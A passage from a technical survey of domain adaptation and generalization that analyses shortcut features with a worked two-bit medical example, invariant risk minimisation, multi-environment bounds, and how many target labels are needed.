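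When $C$ is right only 90% of the time, the clusters contain mixed labels and the guarantee no longer holds, but the procedure still returns $C$. The table compares the target errors of the three approaches in the original two-bit example, with unlimited data.

| Approach | $A$ unrelated to the label | $A$ constant | $A$ reversed | A-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training from the source classifier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
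| Relearning $A$ from $C$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Source teacher, with predictions unaffected by $A$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Cai and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a benchmark of real images where the target contains new subtypes of familiar classes. It performed more than 8% better than methods that match the source and target input distributions. This shift fits the cluster assumption well, since a new breed of dog still resembles other dogs, but the benchmark does not test shortcut learning.

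### Gradual shift

Self-training can also adapt a model to a domain that changes slowly. Kumar, Ma and Liang analysed this case in 2020. Wei and colleagues note that their analysis assumes a small Wasserstein distance between the distributions at consecutive steps.

For example, suppose a measurement is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones, and the classifier uses a cut-off of 0.5. Instrument drift then raises all readings by 0.3 each month. After two months, healthy patients read 0.6 and the original classifier calls everyone ill. A classifier that retrains each month stays correct. In the first month it labels readings of 0.3 and 1.3 correctly and moves its cut-off to 0.8, which separates the next month's readings of 0.6 and 1.6.

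Self-training may correct nothing even when a shortcut weakens just as slowly. Suppose the reliability of $A$ falls by one percentage point a month, from 95% to 50%. Each step flips $A$ in 1% of films, so the average distance moved is only 0.01. A classifier that follows $A$ produces the values of $A$ as pseudo-labels every month, so it learns to follow $A$ again and ends with an error of 50%. The average is small because few films move, but those films cross the decision boundary in a single step. To rule this out, a guarantee would have to limit how far any individual film can move, and a drain would violate that limit because it is either present or absent.

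## Using several training environments

Labelled data from a second hospital can show that the relation between the drain and the diagnosis changes, and the conditional invariant penalty uses that change to reject a shortcut. Each hospital's distribution is one environment. Most methods that use several environments are designed for a target domain from which the developer has no data, a problem called domain generalization.

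### What a second environment reveals

In the two-bit example, let the shortcut $A$ match the label 95% of the time in the first environment and at some other rate in the second. The core bit $C$ matches the label 90% of the time in both. A developer could train in three ways. Ordinary training pools the two data sets, which are the same size here, and minimises the average error. Worst-environment training minimises the highest error in any one environment. Training with a stability rule finds the best classifier that uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

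| Rate of $A$ in the second environment | Average error, $A$ / $C$ | Worst error, $A$ / $C$ | Ordinary training | Worst-environment training | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% / 10% | 5% / 10% | $A$ | $A$ | Cannot reject $A$ |
| 92% | 6.5% / 10% | 8% / 10% | $A$ | $A$ | $C$ |
| 88% | 8.5% / 10% | 12% / 10% | $A$ | $C$ | $C$ |
| 80% | 12.5% / 10% | 20% / 10% | $C$ | $C$ | $C$ |

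Worst-environment training rejects the shortcut only if the shortcut already performs worse than the core feature in some training environment. It improves on ordinary training only when the second rate is between 85% and 90%. The stability rule rejects the shortcut if the two rates differ at all. If the rates are equal, there is no basis for rejecting $A$ under any rule, even if the two hospitals differ in every other respect.

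A small difference is hard to measure, though. With 1,000 examples per environment, the gap between 95% and 92% has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The core feature $C$ has a true gap of zero, but its margin of error is 2.6 points, so it might look unstable in the sample too. Detecting a gap of half a point takes about 15,000 examples per environment.

### Targets outside the mixtures

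Worst-environment training has a guarantee when the target is a mixture of the training environments. If a share $\pi_s$ of the target's labelled examples comes from environment $s$, then every classifier $h$ has target error $\sum_s \pi_s\,\varepsilon_s(h)$. This is a weighted average of its errors in the training environments, so it can't exceed the highest of them. These mixtures form the convex hull of the environments.

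The target in the two-bit example lies outside the hull. $A$ matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 92% in the other, and mixing them can only produce rates in between. Reaching the target's 50% would require weights of $-14$ and $15$, because $-14 \times 0.95 + 15 \times 0.92 = 0.50$. A predictor that follows $A$ errs at most 8% of the time anywhere in the hull but 50% of the time in the target. An environment on the far side of the target would bring the target inside the hull. If $A$ matched the label only 30% of the time in the second hospital, the target would be a mixture of 31% of the first and 69% of the second, and the 10% worst-environment error of following $C$ would be a valid bound.

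Albuquerque and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, bound the error for targets near the hull. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, give the bound as

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_s \pi_s\,\varepsilon_s(h) + d(D_T, D_\pi) + \max_{s,s'} d(D_s, D_{s'}) + G.$$

Here $D_\pi$ is the mixture of source input distributions closest to the target input distribution, and the bound averages the source errors with the same weights $\pi_s$. The distance $d$ is half the HΔH-divergence when the classifiers output labels. The term $G$ is the gap between the labelling functions of the mixture and the target, averaged over whichever of the two input distributions gives the smaller value.

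When the rates are 95% and 92%, $C$ and $A$ disagree on 14% of inputs in the first environment, 16.4% in the second and 50% in the target. The mixture closest to the target is the second environment alone, at a distance of 0.336. The distance between the sources is 0.024, and $G$ is 0.151. The bound is $0.08 + 0.336 + 0.024 + 0.151 = 0.59$ for following $A$ and 0.61 for following $C$. The first environment alone gave 0.57 and 0.62, so adding the second barely helps, and the bound still wrongly ranks $A$ ahead of $C$.

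We can drop the distance between the sources by treating the closest mixture as a single source and applying Ben-David and colleagues' first bound to it, with the total variation distance. This lowers the values to 0.57 and 0.59. With either bound, the developer needs target inputs to calculate the distance to the target and target labels to calculate $G$.

Krueger and colleagues (2021) go beyond the hull by allowing negative weights, a method they call risk extrapolation. If no weight may fall below $-k$, the error of the worst combination of two environments is $(1+k)$ times the higher error minus $k$ times the lower one. This is $0.08 + 0.03k$ for following $A$ and always 0.10 for following $C$, because $C$'s errors are equal. Training therefore switches to $C$ once $k$ exceeds 2/3, although the target corresponds to $k = 14$. This works because the target differs from the second environment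 in the same way as the second differs from the first. In the A-world, $C$ becomes a coin flip only in the target, so the same extrapolation gives an error of 10% for following $C$, while the true error is 50%.

### Robustness to mixtures of labelling rules

A developer who has unlabelled target inputs needs to guard only against uncertainty about their labels. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build a worst-case method on this idea. They estimate the probability of each label given the input, $p_k(y \mid x)$, separately in each of $K$ sources, and assume that the target's labelling rule is close to some mixture of the estimates. Training solves

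$$\min_\theta\, \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_T}\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_1} L\Big(f_\theta(z'),\, \sum_k \beta_k\, p_k(\cdot \mid x)\Big)\right],$$

where $z(x)$ are the features of a network trained on all the sources and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The mixing weights $\beta$ must stay within a distance $\epsilon_2$ of equal weights. The inner maximum moves each target input's features by up to $\epsilon_1$, which protects against a small and unrepresentative target sample. The algorithm repeats three steps: it shifts the features to raise the loss, gives more weight to the sources whose labels the classifier fits worst, and then updates the classifier to lower the loss.

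In the two-bit example, when the bits conflict, $C$ is right 32% of the time in the environment with a rate of 95% and 44% in the one with 92%. $A$ is therefore right more often than $C$ in every mixture of the two, and the robust classifier follows $A$. With rates of 95% and 80%, $C$ is right in 32% and 69% of conflicts. If $\beta$ is free and $\epsilon_1$ is zero, $C$ is right with probability 56% in the worst mixture, so the classifier follows $C$ by a small margin. In the target, $C$ is right in 90% of conflicts. No mixture reaches that figure with either pair of environments, so the target is not covered.

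Kim and colleagues designed the method for several sources, but all their experiments use only one source. They drew ten random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the source, and treated them as separate sources. They tested the method on three benchmarks with shortcuts, holding out one combination of label and shortcut in each as the target: waterbirds on land, blond men, and green zeros in a version of coloured MNIST that contains only zeros and ones. The table gives target accuracy.

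| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Worst-group training on the source, with annotated shortcuts | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned on a few target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| The same method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
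| Worst-group training that includes labelled target examples | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The gains over ordinary training are 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured MNIST. The first two are striking because the method had only 56 unlabelled target images for Waterbirds and 1,387 for CelebA. But all the images in each of these two target sets have the same label. A classifier that answered "waterbird" for every picture would score 100% on the Waterbirds target, so the gains don't show whether the classifier has learned to ignore the background or has just shifted towards the target's class. On coloured MNIST, accuracy is still far below that of guessing.

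The theory doesn't explain the gains either. Random subsamples of one source all contain the same shortcut. In the two-bit example with 5,000 source examples, each subsample would have about 140 conflicts, and $C$ would be right in about 32% of them, typically give or take four points. No mixture would bring that share near 50%, so the robust classifier would still follow $A$.

### Invariant risk minimisation

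Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the stability rule into a training objective for neural networks. They look for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every environment } e,$$

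where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

With rates of 95% and 92%, a representation that keeps only $C$ meets the constraint, because the best prediction is a probability of 90% in both environments. A representation that keeps only $A$ fails, because the best prediction changes from 95% to 92%. Keeping both bits also fails, because the probability that $C$ is right when the bits conflict changes from 32% to 44%. This works only if the loss scores probabilities. If $R_e$ were the error rate, the best predictor using only $A$ would follow $A$ in both environments, so the representation that keeps only $A$ would also meet the constraint.

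The constraint is hard to impose on a network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the network's scores by a factor $w$ and penalise the squared derivative of each environment's loss at $w = 1$:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \alpha \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

If an environment would prefer more or less confident predictions, the derivative isn't zero.

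The weight $\alpha$ must be large. An ordinary classifier that uses both bits has an average cross-entropy of 0.139 per environment, compared with 0.325 for one that uses only $C$. Summed over the two environments, its cross-entropy is 0.37 lower, while its total penalty is only 0.00028. It therefore has the lower training objective unless $\alpha$ exceeds about 1,300. The penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates.

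With a large enough $\alpha$, two environments suffice in this example because only the rate at which $A$ matches the label can vary. The derivative in the penalty is linear in that rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them.

The rule can also reject a core feature. If the share of ill patients differs between the hospitals, the probability of illness given $C = 1$ also differs, as it did in the ward where only 10% were ill. The conditional penalty from the section on alignment would keep $C$, because it compares the features within each class.

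### Stability without low error

Features with a stable relation to the label don't guarantee a low target error. Suppose a representation gives a 5% error on clear films and a 50% error on blurred ones in every hospital. If 10% of the training films are blurred, the training error is 9.5%. In a hospital where 60% are blurred, the error is 32%, although the relation between the features and the label hasn't changed.

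Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, separate the two causes with an exact equation, whereas the bounds only limit the loss from above. For the best source predictor on a fixed representation, the target cross-entropy equals the source cross-entropy plus a label term, for the change in the label given the features, and a covariate term, for the change in how often each feature value occurs. Invariant risk minimisation controls only the label term, while domain-adversarial training controls only the covariate term. Wu, Guo and colleagues report experiments in which the neglected covariate term hurt invariant risk minimisation.

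If the representation keeps only $A$ and the first environment is the source, the equation gives a target loss of $0.20 + 1.32 + 0 = 1.52$. If it keeps only $C$, the target loss is 0.33, the same as the source loss. The label term identifies the shortcut, but measuring it requires target labels. With a second labelled environment, the developer can instead measure the change between the two sources. At rates of 95% and 92%, that change is 0.088, a fifteenth of the 1.32 change between the first source and the target. Comparing the sources shows that $A$ is unstable, but not how much it will raise the target loss. For several sources, Wu, Guo and colleagues therefore add a term for how well stability in the sources carries over to the target.

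### How many environments are enough?

A network needs more environments when its inputs contain many possible shortcuts. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) determined how many are needed in a simple model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The core features have the same means in every environment, while the $d$ shortcut features have a different vector of means $\mu_e$ in each. The learner observes a linear mixture of the core and shortcut features.

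Suppose that the classifier uses a weighted sum of the shortcuts, with weights $v$, and that the noise is the same everywhere. The sum looks invariant if its mean is the same in all $E$ training environments:

$$v \cdot \mu_1 = v \cdot \mu_2 = \dots = v \cdot \mu_E.$$

These are $E - 1$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so they have a solution other than zero whenever $E \le d$. For example, let two shortcuts have means $(1, 2)$ in one hospital and $(2, 1)$ in another. Each shortcut is unstable, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both hospitals. A classifier that adds this sum to the core features meets the constraint and has a lower training loss than one that uses the core features alone, so invariant risk minimisation selects it. In a new hospital with means of $(-1, -1)$, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training hospital with means of $(1, 1)$ would have ruled out this classifier, because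 the sum has a mean of 2 there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case with $d$ shortcut features, $d + 1$ environments are enough to rule out classifiers that use shortcuts, provided the environments' means aren't specially aligned. With $d$ or fewer, training can still select such a classifier. For 1,000 shortcut features, the developer would need data from 1,001 hospitals.

Their result for non-linear representations is more discouraging. They construct a classifier that uses only the core features on inputs resembling the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on all other inputs. Hardly any training examples fall in this second group, so the classifier's penalty is close to zero. But nearly all target inputs fall in it if the shortcut's means in the target are far from those in training. For example, a network might ignore the types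 of drain it saw in training but rely on a new type with a much stronger signal. Adding more environments doesn't remove the problem, because the penalty only constrains the network where there are training data.

Later methods need fewer environments in the linear case because they compare more than the means. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) also uses the covariances of the features within each class. Core directions have the same covariance in every environment. If the covariance changes in every shortcut direction, two environments are enough to separate the core directions from the rest. In the two-bit example with values of $\pm 1$, the variance of $A$ within a class is 0.19 at a rate of 95% and 0.29 at 92%, while the variance of $C$ is 0.36 in both environments.

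In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) analyze a method that matches feature distributions in several rounds and discards more shortcut directions each time. They prove that a number of environments proportional to $\log d$ is enough for this method, where $d$ is the number of shortcut features. For 1,000 shortcut features, $\log d$ is about 7, but the number of environments also depends on the constant that multiplies it.

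Both guarantees assume normally distributed features, linear mixing and shortcut covariances that vary enough between environments. They also assume that the covariances of the core features don't vary. If one hospital has better X-ray machines, the edge of the lung, a core feature, is less noisy there, and a method that compares covariances could reject it. Neither guarantee resolves the objection about non-linear networks.

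### Features that are stable only in training

However many environments the developer has, a feature may be stable in all of them and change in the target. Wang and colleagues build a bound around this possibility by splitting a representation into three parts:

- domain-invariant features, whose distribution is the same in all sources and all possible targets;
- spuriously invariant features, whose distribution is the same in all sources but different in some target;
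- domain-variant features, whose distribution differs between sources.

Their bound for a target $T$ is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_s \pi_s\,\varepsilon_s(h) + K\left[\tfrac13 \min_{D \in U} d_v(D_T, D) + \tfrac13 \max_{s,s'} d_v(D_s, D_{s'}) + \tfrac{B}{3} \sup_{h'} \int h'(3\phi)\, d\phi + G\right].$$

The distance $d_v$ compares only the domain-variant features and gives more weight to values that a classifier reacts to strongly. The set $U$ contains distributions of these features that are about as close to the sources as the sources are to each other. $B$ is the largest change in the density of the spuriously invariant features $\phi$ between the sources and the target, and the integral measures how strongly a classifier could react to these features. $K$ limits how fast the loss grows with the prediction error, and $G$ is again a gap between labelling functions. The theorem assumes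 that the domain-invariant features completely determine the label.

Wang and colleagues conclude that two common techniques, alignment and augmentation, complement each other. Aligning the sources removes the domain-variant features and therefore both distances. Augmentation, which creates artificial environments, can reduce the term for spuriously invariant features, but only if it changes one of those features. For example, software that adds and removes drains would make a previously stable drain feature vary between environments, and alignment could then remove that feature.

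The bound fails for shortcuts like $A$ because the definitions compare how often each feature occurs, not how it relates to the label. In the paper's own illustration, the label is a shape, and in both training environments every circle is blue and every square is red. In the target, the colours are swapped. Half the images are blue in every domain, so colour is domain-invariant by Wang and colleagues' definition, although they count it as spuriously invariant. Once alignment has removed the varying background texture, every term of the bound is zero for a classifier that predicts shape from colour, yet its target error is 100%.

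The proof wrongly replaces the difference between two joint distributions with the differences between the distributions of their separate features. The joint distribution of shape and colour changes completely, even though the distribution of each feature alone stays the same. The proof also assumes that the network's activation function is convex, but the usual sigmoid function is not.

The three-way split remains useful if we instead define it by each feature's relation to the label. If $A$ has rates of 95% and 92% in training, it is domain-variant. If its rates are equal in training but 50% in the target, it is spuriously invariant. In the A-world, $C$ is the spuriously invariant feature. We can identify only the domain-variant features from source data, because the other two kinds both have the same relation to the label in every source.

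The experiments support the advice about augmentation when the domains differ in visual style. Wang and colleagues trained on three domains and tested on a fourth, using a method that mixes the styles of images from different domains. The table gives average target accuracy.

| Benchmark | No artificial domains | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from four collections | 62.3% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
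| PACS | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

A second experiment combined this augmentation with alignment. For seven of the twelve targets, the gap between target and source error was smallest with both techniques and largest with neither. For PACS photographs, alignment widened the gap and raised the training error considerably. The gap is an imperfect measure, because a method can shrink it by doing worse on the source.

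Wang and colleagues also tracked how well a domain classifier could distinguish the sources during training. Alignment made the sources harder to distinguish, but invariant risk minimisation did not. This is consistent with its objective, which constrains the prediction given the features but not the distribution of the features.

### Changes in class proportions and features together

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, compare the features within each class, which does reveal a shortcut like $A$. They hold out one training environment as a stand-in for the target and bound its error using the others. Let $\pi_T(c)$ and $\pi_S(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in the held-out environment and in the remaining ones, $\varepsilon_{S,c}$ the average loss on class $c$ in the latter, and $P_{T,c}$ and $P_{S,c}$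 the feature distributions within the class. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \sum_c |\pi_T(c) - \pi_S(c)|\,\varepsilon_{S,c}(h) + K \sum_c \pi_T(c)\, W(P_{T,c}, P_{S,c}),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features. To prove it, first change the class shares while keeping each class's loss, which adds at most the first sum. Then change the features within each class, which adds at most the second.

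If the representation keeps only $A$, the bound for moving from the environment with a rate of 95% to the one with 92% is $0.05 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.08$, which is the exact error. For the real target, the bound is also exact, at 0.50 for keeping only $A$ and 0.10 for keeping only $C$. The earlier bound for conditionally invariant components gives the same values, and both bounds require target labels. The bound is looser when only the class shares change. If 10% of target patients are ill instead of half, it gives 0.18 for following $C$, whose error stays at 0.10.

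Yeom and colleagues then replace the Wasserstein term with an alignment loss that training can reduce. This loss is small when each example lies close to the average features of its class in the other environments. Their theorem bounds the Wasserstein term by the sum of this loss, the spread of the features around those averages, and the diameter $R$ of the feature space. But two distributions in a space of diameter $R$ are at most $R$ apart, and the other two quantities are never negative. The theorem therefore never improves on the trivial bound of $R$, however far training reduces the loss. The proof contains a negative term that would tighten the bound, the logarithm of the number of domain-class combinations, but the theorem omits it.

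For an arbitrary new target, Yeom and colleagues add the Wasserstein distance between the target and a mixture of the sources to their bound. With rates of 95% and 92%, the closest mixture is again the second environment, and the bound is $0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50$ for following $A$ and 0.52 for following $C$. This is tighter than Albuquerque and colleagues' bound, but it still depends on the unknown distance from the hull and still wrongly ranks following $A$ ahead of following $C$.

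The alignment loss may still be a useful training signal. Over the course of training on VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, the loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap between target and source error. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. The full method also simulates adaptation to held-out environments and blends the features of different examples, which raised accuracy to 81.0%.

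Yeom and colleagues compared their method with the two older approaches on VLCS and three other benchmarks. Each figure is an average over targets held out of training.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Worst-environment training | Yeom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 70.9% |
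| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.1% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 52.6% |

Neither older approach reliably beats ordinary training. On four of five further benchmarks with unequal class proportions, both had lower average accuracy than ordinary training. The domains in these benchmarks differ mainly in style, location or how people collected the images, with no deliberately added shortcut whose strength varies between the training environments. Where researchers did add one, as in the coloured digits of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, relying on features that were stable across the training environments did far better than ordinary training when the colours were reversed.

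## Using a few target labels, or refusing to certify

Training environments can't show how a feature behaves in a target that differs from all of them, no matter how many there are. A developer who can label even a few target examples can check this directly. Otherwise, the developer may prefer a learner that sometimes declines to give a guarantee.

### Weighting source and target errors

Suppose the developer has $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ labelled target examples, usually far fewer. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted error on the two samples,

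$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the target labels, $\alpha = 1$ ignores the source, and $\alpha = n_T/(n_T+n_S)$ pools the two samples.

Let $\Gamma$ be half the HΔH-divergence plus $\lambda$. The basic bound holds in both directions, so the source and target errors of any classifier in the class differ by at most $\Gamma$, and its weighted error differs from its target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\Gamma$. Now compare the learner's choice $\hat h$ with $h_T^*$, the classifier with the lowest target error. On the sample, the weighted error of $\hat h$ is no higher than that of $h_T^*$. Converting weighted error to target error costs up to $(1-\alpha)\Gamma$ for each of the two classifiers. Adding the sampling error gives their Theorem 3, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

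$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n_T} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_S}}\,\sqrt{2d\log(2(m+1)) + 2\log\tfrac{8}{\delta}} + 2(1-\alpha)\,\Gamma.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension and $m = n_S + n_T$. When the developer estimates the divergence from unlabelled samples, $\Gamma$ also includes the sampling term for that estimate.

The target labels change what the learner picks only if $\alpha$ is large enough. In the two-bit example with unlimited data, the weighted error is $0.05 + 0.45\,\alpha$ for following $A$ and 0.10 for following $C$, so the learner picks the shortcut unless $\alpha$ exceeds $1/9$. A developer who pools 100 target labels with 10,000 source examples gives the target a weight of about 1% and still gets the shortcut. The developer would need more than 1,250 target labels in the pool for the learner to follow $C$.

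### When source data stop helping

To find the best weight, Ben-David and colleagues simplify the bound by dropping constants and logarithms. With unlimited source data, the simplified excess over the lowest target error is

$$2\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_T}} + 2(1-\alpha)\,\Gamma.$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so its minimum lies at one end. If $\sqrt{d/n_T}$ is larger than $\Gamma$, the best weight is 0. If it is smaller, the best weight is 1. The switch happens at

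$$n_T = \frac{d}{\Gamma^2}.$$

Above this number of target labels, $\alpha = 1$ is also best for any finite amount of source data. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the switch with $d = 1{,}601$ and $\Gamma = 0.715$, values close to those in their product-review experiment. The threshold is then about 3,130 target labels, beyond which even an infinite source sample only makes the bound worse. Below the threshold, the best weight falls gradually as the source sample grows. (They also describe a second threshold, below which a small source sample is not worth using. Their own formula gives such a sample a small weight instead of none.)

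The threshold of 3,130 labels illustrates the trade-off but isn't a guide to how many labels to collect. At that threshold, the simplified excess is $2 \times 0.715 = 1.43$, so the bound is vacuous. With the constants and logarithm of Theorem 3 restored and a million examples in total, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 360,000.

When Ben-David and colleagues plotted test error on the reviews against $\alpha$, the curves had much the same shape as the bound, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. With enough target labels, ignoring the source data worked best, however much of it they had. But they set $\lambda$ to zero in the bound, which a developer who suspects a shortcut can't do.

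Feng and Tian estimate $\Gamma$, including $\lambda$, from the labelled samples. Their rule pools the data if the estimate is below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n_T}$, and otherwise uses the target labels alone. Up to constants, the result is never worse than training on the target labels alone. But the estimate of $\lambda$ is only accurate to within about $\sqrt{d/n_T}$, which is also the margin for learning the target task from scratch. In the two-bit example, $d = 4$ and $\Gamma = 0.56$, so the simplified threshold is only 13 labels.

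### Choosing between two known candidates

Learning a classifier with 1,601 adjustable weights takes many target labels because they have to rule out a vast number of alternatives. A developer who has already narrowed the choice to two classifiers needs far fewer labels.

Suppose the candidates are following $C$ and following $A$. For each labelled target example, record $+1$ if only $C$ is right, $-1$ if only $A$ is right and 0 if both are right or both wrong. In the C-world, the target in which the shortcut $A$ has become a coin flip, the average of these scores is $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$. The developer chooses wrongly only if the sample average is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality for scores between $-1$ and 1 bounds the probability of this by

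$$e^{-n(0.40)^2/2} = e^{-0.08\,n},$$

which drops below 5% at $n = 38$. In the A-world, the gap between the candidates is 0.45, so 38 labels are enough there too.

An example on which the bits agree can't favour either candidate, so the developer needs fewer labels if they request them only for inputs on which $C$ and $A$ disagree. The average score then rises to 0.80 and the bound becomes $e^{-0.32\,n}$, which requires 10 labels. Since the bits disagree on half the target inputs, the developer needs about 20 unlabelled X-rays to find 10 such inputs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for such small samples. An exact calculation shows that 9 labels are enough for randomly chosen inputs, and 3 are enough for inputs on which the bits disagree, because a majority of three is right with probability 97.2%.

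| Task in the two-bit example | Target labels for 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|
| Choose between $C$ and $A$, labelling only their disagreements | 10 |
| Choose between $C$ and $A$, labelling at random | 38 |
| Choose the best of all 16 classifiers, labelling at random | 220 |

The last row is higher because four classifiers differ from $C$ on only one of the four inputs, so their target error is only 20 percentage points worse.

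These figures assume that someone has already found $C$. Ordinary training on the source produces only $A$, and if $A$'s features no longer contain $C$, comparing $A$ with slight variants of itself would not help. Producing a second candidate requires annotations, another environment, or medical knowledge. The labelled inputs must also be a random sample of the new hospital's patients, or of the patients on whom the candidates disagree, so using only films from patients who already have a drain would not work.

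### The transfer exponent

The total $\Gamma$ can be large even when source data are very useful, so Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the relation between the domains differently. Write $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ for the excess errors of $h$, meaning its source or target error minus the lowest such error in the class. A number $\rho > 0$ is a transfer exponent if some constant $K$ satisfies

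$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \le K\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Under this condition, a classifier close to the best in the source must also be close to the best in the target. With $\rho = 1$, the target excess is at most proportional to the source excess. With $\rho = 2$ and $K = 1$, a source excess of 1% allows a target excess of up to 10%.

One of their examples shows the difference from the older measures. The classifiers are cut-offs on a line, and the correct cut-off is 1/2 in both domains. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, while target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, so the basic bound never falls below 0.5. But misplacing the cut-off by a small distance $t$ gives an error of $t/2$ in the source and $t$ in the target. Hence $\rho = 1$ with $K = 2$, and enough source data bring the target error arbitrarily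 close to zero.

The transfer exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, which no symmetric distance can reflect. If source inputs become rare near the correct cut-off, misplacing it by $t$ might add only about $t^2$ to the source error but $t$ to the target error, which gives $\rho = 2$. In the opposite direction, the exponent would be 1.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the best achievable target excess is

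$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}.$$

The numbers $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe the label noise, where 1 is the easiest case. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) expresses the same result as an effective sample size. When the two domains are equally noisy, $n_S$ source examples are about as useful as $n_S^{1/\rho}$ target examples. With $\rho = 2$, 10,000 source labels are about as useful as 100 target labels.

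The minimum implies that one could match the best rate by using only the more informative of the two samples, but which sample is more informative depends on the unknown $\rho$. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid having to know $\rho$ by minimising source error among classifiers whose error on the target labels is close to the lowest.

In the two-bit example, no finite exponent exists. The predictor that follows $A$ has the lowest source error in the class, so its source excess is 0, while its target excess is $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$. The definition would require $0.40^{\rho} \le K \times 0$, which is false for every finite $\rho$ and $K$. The source part of the rate therefore never shrinks, and only target labels reduce the guaranteed error.

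Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a modified exponent that compares each classifier with the best source classifier instead of the best target classifier. It can be finite here, but the source part of the resulting bound then includes the target excess of the best source classifier, 0.40. *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves a similar limit for linear regression. If the best source model may have a target excess of up to $\epsilon_0$, no method can guarantee an expected excess below a constant times

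$$\min\left\{\frac{d\sigma^2}{n_T},\ \epsilon_0\right\},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. In the hard case behind the proof, the source sample is independent of the coefficients that determine the target, so even infinitely many source examples reveal nothing about them.

An infinite exponent is consistent with the figure of 10 labels. The exponent describes whether doing well in the source implies doing well in the target, and it doesn't account for the separate knowledge that the right classifier is one of two.

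Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for a developer who pays different prices for source and target labels. It buys labels from both domains in batches of growing cost and may stop once all classifiers that fit the source sample nearly as well as the best one agree on almost all unlabelled target inputs. The guarantee assumes that the best source classifier is also the best in the target, and the procedure can produce a false certificate when this assumption fails. In the two-bit example, a large source sample eliminates every classifier except $A$, so no other classifier is left to disagree with it. If source labels are cheap, the procedure stops there and returns the shortcut, although a few of the target labels it has already bought could have exposed the mistake.

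### Pre-trained models and the number of target labels

Developers today usually adjust a large pre-trained model with a small target sample rather than train a classifier from scratch. Many earlier analyses of this practice bound the error by a sum such as $m^{-a} + n^{-b}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples, $n$ is the number of target labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In these bounds, a larger source sample reduces the first term but doesn't change how fast the second falls as $n$ grows. But experiments suggest that larger pre-trained models need fewer target labels.

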